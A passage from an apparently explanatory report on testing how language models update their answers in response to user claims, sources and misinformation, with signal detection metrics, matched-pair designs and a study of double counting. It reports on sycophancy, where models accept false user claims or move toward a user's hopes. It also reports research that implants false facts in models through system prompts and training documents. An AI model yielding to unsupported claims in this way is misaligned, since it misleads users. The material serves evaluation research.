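| A | 20 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

A can hardly tell true claims from false ones. B and C do so almost equally well, but C changes its answers less readily. A test that counted only false claims would rate A and B as equal and C as the best. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that models with equal discrimination can have very different criteria and then need different remedies. A developer could get C to accept more corrections by making it change its answers more readily, though it would also accept more false claims. The same change to A would make it accept nearly as many extra falsehoods as corrections.

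Some attempts to protect models from misinformation only raise the criterion. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested methods such as warning a model or showing it example messages beforehand. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, three kinds of message, one of them unrelated to the misinformation, raised the criterion by 0.28 to 0.33 but changed the AUC, another measure of discrimination, by less than 0.005. But an instruction to be sceptical, without examples, raised GPT-OSS-20B's AUC from 0.73 to 0.82.

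If a model never changes its answer, its acceptance rates are zero and *z* is infinite, so the rates need a correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials. With 100 true and 100 false claims, this model then correctly gets a sensitivity of zero. But with 20 true claims and 100 false ones, the correction alone would give it a sensitivity of 0.60. A test should therefore use as many true claims as false ones.

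### Judging an update by its support

The scoring so far depends on whether the claim a model accepts is true, which can be unfair in a single case. For a model without search, a user's unsupported claim that someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis was the same evidence in October 2026 as in December, but the same answer would be scored wrong in one month and right in the other.

A better test counts a hit when the model accepts a well-supported claim and a false alarm when it accepts a poorly supported one. Some of the well-supported claims should be false and some of the poorly supported ones true. Otherwise a model could score well just by knowing which claims are true.

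Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, scored support and outcome separately. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what number a named news outlet had given, and asked again. The outlet's number was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Source discernment is the correlation between how far a model's answer moved and how reliable the outlet was. Truth discernment is the correlation between how far the answer moved and how much closer the outlet's number was to the truth than the model's first answer.

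No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored highest for truth discernment, at 0.22, but only 0.03 for source discernment. Newer and larger models generally did better on truth but not on sources. When the researchers asked the models to rate each outlet first, the ratings were moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.41 with published ratings), and the models' changes in belief only partly followed their own ratings (0.46).

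Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the reliability of outlets independently of the truth of their claims, so reliable outlets made false claims as often as unreliable ones did. A model that trusted reliable outlets more would have reasoned well without getting closer to the truth, so judging it by outcomes alone would be misleading.

The third score, correct defence, is the share of right answers that a model keeps when an outlet contradicts them. GPT-5 did best, at 92 per cent, but a model that never changed its answers would get 100. The score also penalises a model that guessed right and then sensibly gave some weight to a reliable outlet.

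### A test built from matched pairs

A tester can find out what a model responds to by writing two versions of a case that differ in only one respect. The table lists five such pairs, using examples and calculations from earlier sections.

| What differs | Example | What a calibrated model does |
|---|---|---|
| True or false claim | A user says without evidence that an office has a new holder, and names the right person or a wrong one | Moves equally, unless it can check the claim |
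| Independent or copied reports | Twenty people each look at the restaurant in Canberra, or one looks and nineteen repeat the post | Raises the log odds of closure by 8.1 or by 0.4 |
| Fixed or changing fact | Two independent reports contradict a well-known fixed fact, or the name of an officeholder a year after the cutoff | Moves equally, but ends at a probability of 0.00008 or 0.95 |
| One or many speakers | One person repeats a post three times, or three people repeat it once each without checking | Hardly moves after the first report in either case |
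| Supported or bare assertion | An employee states the 90-day expenses limit with or without a link to the finance policy | Moves further with the link, if the policy supports the claim |

A test should also combine the pairs. For example, one person might look at the restaurant on three different days, giving three observations, while three other people repeat one post without looking for themselves. A model that counted speakers would get both cases wrong, yet it might pass a simpler test in which every new speaker also brought a new observation. Combinations also matter because GPT-6 Sol gave weight to separate observations in one of the earlier experiments but almost none when the sources' track records also varied.

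Choosing one option from each of five pairs gives 32 versions of each claim, though a few make no sense. With 100 claims in each version, a measured rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a large fault but not to rank two similar models.

Wording can distort these measurements. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for fixing the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer, and for never varying the template. It cites work in which formatting changes that preserved meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. In *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, stronger disagreement from users generally made the models accept more misleading feedback, while their acceptance of correct feedback often stayed the same or rose. A tester should therefore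 write each pair in several ways and use the same wording and force on both sides.

### A test with an exact right answer

Most pairs show whether a model moved further in one case than in the other, but not whether it moved by the right amount. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses artificial cases in which the right amount can be calculated exactly.

Each case has a hidden yes-or-no answer and a prior probability of "yes" of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Two sources make three reports each, and each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right. The correlation between errors in reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, a source's three reports are independent even though they carry the same source label. At 1, a source's second and third reports always repeat its first.

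To produce the levels in between, each source first forms a view, which is right with probability *a*, and each of its reports then misstates that view with probability *e*. The two numbers satisfy

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=0.65$$

At a correlation of 0.3, for example, the source is right about 75 per cent of the time, and each report misstates the source's view about 20 per cent of the time. The prompt includes all these numbers, so the model has the information it needs to calculate the correct probability.

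The researchers asked four models for the probability of "yes", first with no special instruction and then with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as 65 per cent reliable and ignore the rest. This instruction was meant to prevent double counting.

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and all six reports say "yes". If each source only repeats itself, the six amount to two independent reports. They multiply the odds by (0.65/0.35)², or 3.4, so the correct probability is 0.78, which is also the result of following the instruction. If all six reports are independent, they multiply the odds by about 41 and the correct probability is 0.98, but following the instruction still gives 0.78.

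It can reverse the answer. If the first report from each of the two sources is "yes" and the other four reports are "no", the instruction gives a probability of 0.78, while the correct probability for independent reports is 0.22.

In all 744 cases with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction, giving probabilities within 0.001 of the one it implies. Their mean squared error against the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

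The instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because it discarded four good reports when both models were already allowing for the correlation by the right amount. Without the instruction, Opus was within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 of the 744 cases, and Sol was in all of them.

The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 show when the same instruction helps. The table gives mean squared errors. The third column is the error of any model that follows the instruction exactly.

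| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source, in independent reports | Error of the instruction itself | Haiku without it | Haiku with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Without the instruction, Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source, at every level of dependence between the reports. The instruction corrected this when the reports were copies or near copies, but did more harm than good when they were mostly independent.

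GPT-6 Luna's answers, by contrast, stayed too close to the prior. With independent errors, it matched the instruction's answer in only 165 of the 744 cases, and in 164 of those the matching answer was the prior itself. Its error still fell by 0.014, because the instruction moved its answers away from the prior in roughly the right direction. The models that followed the instruction most closely improved least, so a developer who measured only compliance would have misjudged which models benefited most from it.

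A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that how much other reports from one source add depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. This note did almost no damage (the largest loss was 0.0002), but it also helped Haiku much less with pure copies than the strict instruction did (0.003 against 0.030).

The near-perfect results for Opus and Sol depend on the information in the prompt. In a later run on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the correlation only in words and left out *a* and *e*. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 before. This run also used a different prompt and, for Opus, a different service to run the model, but the missing numbers are the most likely reason for the drop. Real web pages never state how correlated their errors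 are. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can do the calculation, but leaves open how well they estimate its inputs.

Shao and colleagues also explain how to test such an instruction when nobody knows the correct probability. Let *b* be that probability, *q* the model's answer, and *Y* equal 1 if the truth is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The expected squared error against the outcome, known as the Brier score, is

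$$E[(q-Y)^2]=b(1-b)+(q-b)^2$$

The first term is the same whatever the model answers. A tester can therefore run the model with and without the instruction on real questions whose answers are known, and the difference in Brier scores estimates how much closer to *b* the instruction brings it. One outcome is weak evidence of whether an update was justified, but over many cases the model that stays closest to the evidence gets the best average score. The cases have to be representative, because if users are wrong in every case, a model that ignores them scores best.

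### Comparing an update with a model's own beliefs

Many questions have neither a known correct probability nor an agreed answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model's update is consistent with its other beliefs. They ask the model for four probabilities: the prior probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens, the probability of that evidence if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine what the fourth should be.

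For instance, a model might estimate that a negotiation has a 0.4 chance of success, and that the chance of an early concession is 0.6 if the negotiation will succeed and 0.3 if it won't. Those estimates imply that the chance of success after an early concession is 0.57. If the model's estimate after a concession is only 0.50, it has updated too little to be consistent with its earlier estimates.

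The researchers asked for the last probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person expecting the outcome, and with the user expecting it. The third person serves as a control, because anyone's opinion may carry some information. GPT-4o mini's log odds rose by 0.32 when the third person gave the opinion and by only 0.08 more when the user did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the third person's opinion lowered the log odds slightly, and they were 0.62 higher when the user gave the opinion instead. Comparing only the neutral and user versions would have shown shifts of 0.40 and 0.55, hiding most of this difference between the models.

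Sycophancy can reduce a model's error by accident. If the model in the example moved from 0.50 to 0.57 because the user sounded hopeful, its inconsistency would disappear, even though the user had given no reason. Adding the user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 in cases where the model had already moved too far, and lowered it by 0.104 where it had moved too little. The average change over all cases was only −0.012, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the user's opinion hardly mattered. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since pushing up a figure that is already too high always increases its error.

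The method has two weaknesses. It tests coherence, so a model with an absurd prior and matching absurd updates would pass. The predicted probability also leaves out the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that rightly gave some weight to a well-informed user would appear to be wrong.

### The evidence sensitivity index

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose a simpler measure. Their evidence sensitivity index is the rate at which beliefs change when there is new evidence, minus the rate at which they change when there is none:

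$$\text{ESI}=P(\text{change}\mid\text{evidence})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{no evidence})$$

The index runs from −1 to 1, and a model that never changes gets 0. If the true corrections in the signal detection example came with evidence and the false claims did not, model A would score 0.1, B 0.6 and C 0.45. Unlike *d′*, the index does not assume bell curves, but it rates C below B even though they discriminate about equally well.

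BeliefShift tests how well a model tracks a user's changing beliefs. The model reads up to 50 sessions with a simulated user and estimates what that user thinks about matters such as vaccines or products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42 when they could retrieve earlier sessions. These scores don't directly measure how easily users changed the models' own answers. The formula would also work for a model's own beliefs if it accounted for the direction of each change. It now counts any sufficiently large change, so a model that moved the wrong way after good evidence would still get credit.

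### Eliciting a belief

All these measures need a figure for what the model believes, and that figure can change with how the tester asks for it. In Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*, models gave the probability of a statement before and after reading one more sentence that made it more or less likely. When the three main models gave a single figure, between 25 and 42 per cent of their answers were probabilities of at most 5 per cent or at least 95 per cent. If a model starts at 100 per cent, its answer cannot rise, so supporting evidence appears to have no effect.

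Asking models for five estimates with weights, and averaging them, cut the share of extreme answers to between 4 and 14 per cent. It also made the models seem less responsive, as the average movement in the right direction fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points for OLMo-2 and from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. BASIL tested three methods, and the least consistent results came from asking the model how often it would give an answer if asked ten times.

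Rounding also causes trouble near the extremes. A stated 99 per cent could mean anything from 98.5 to 99.5, and the odds at those two points differ by a factor of three. When a fact is as familiar as Australia's capital, a tester should either use the probabilities the model assigns to words, if the developer provides them, or switch to a fact the model is less certain about.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. Jhang introduced the same sentence either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". With "Someone said that", GPT-6.1 Sol moved 5.4 points less, and the share of its answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from 9 to 12 per cent. A model should give hearsay less weight, but hearsay in favour of a claim should not make the model believe it less. A comparison of true and false claims would be invalid if only the false ones began with "Someone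 said".

Testing a model on related facts is a better way to measure how firmly it holds an answer than repeating the same question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After it read misleading context, such as other participants agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 per cent. When other participants contradicted Qwen2.5-32B, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on questions where it knew the related facts best and by 26 points where it knew them least. The study used only fixed facts and misleading context, so it shows which beliefs a model holds firmly but not whether that firmness is justified.

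### Telling belief from going along

A test needs to measure both a model's stated views and its actions, since Geng and colleagues' tasks showed that actions can change when stated views don't. It also has to distinguish a model that has adopted a claim from one that is working within a premise. To do this, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put a false fact in the system prompt and count only the replies that act on it and don't name the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning.

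By that measure, an ordinary Qwen3-8B believed 9 per cent of the false facts on simple questions. It also acted on other false facts, but nearly always said where they had come from. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, with each document's fact included in the prompt, it believed 86 per cent. The models also had to debug code whose correct fix depended on the fact, and estimate quantities that depended on it only through several steps.

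A tester can apply the same rule to a user's claim. "Since you've said that parliament is in Sydney, here are flights to Sydney" attributes the claim to the user, while "Parliament sits in Sydney, so here are your flights" adopts it. The rule doesn't prove that a model has resisted a claim, because a model can accept one without comment, as Gemini did when it edited the newsletter.

The rule also becomes unreliable when used as a training target. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for not mentioning the prompt, its belief rate rose, but they warn that the rate then became harder to trust. As a check, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity while it answered. False facts in the prompt raised this measure well above its usual level in the original model, but not in the trained models.

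### Before and after exposure

To test the effect of memory, the tester first asks a set of questions with memory off, then has a user state the claim in a conversation with memory on. The tester then asks the same questions in two fresh conversations, one with memory on and one with it off. The difference between the two new sets of answers is the effect of memory. The new answers with memory off should match the first set, and if they don't, the developer has probably changed the model in the meantime.

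A second account should go through the same steps with an unrelated conversation of similar length, since merely labelling text as memories can change a model's answers. If the second account also starts to give the false answer, the claim has leaked between users. BeliefShift partly runs this test by comparing models with and without earlier sessions. Retrieving those sessions made the models better at following users' real changes of mind but hardly affected how well they resisted changes without evidence.

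Half of the claims should be true updates. The tester should later correct the false ones and ask again, because storing a falsehood and failing to replace it after a correction are separate failures.

For retraining, the cleanest comparison is to train two copies of one model on the same text, add the test claims to only one copy's training data, and then question both with an empty context. Comparing an old release with a new one is much weaker because many other things have changed as well. The claims should include true and false versions of the same statements, as in Sutradhar and Roger's set, and events from before and after the knowledge cutoff. Some claims should appear in a hundred copies of one document and others in a hundred separately gathered reports. If the model learns both equally well, its training is sensitive to how often a claim appears rather than how much independent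 evidence supports it.

As tests of implanted beliefs showed, the questions have to go beyond the wording of the training text. They should also test for damage unrelated to the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including places the researchers had invented. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, though their scores on three standard ability tests stayed within the margin of error.
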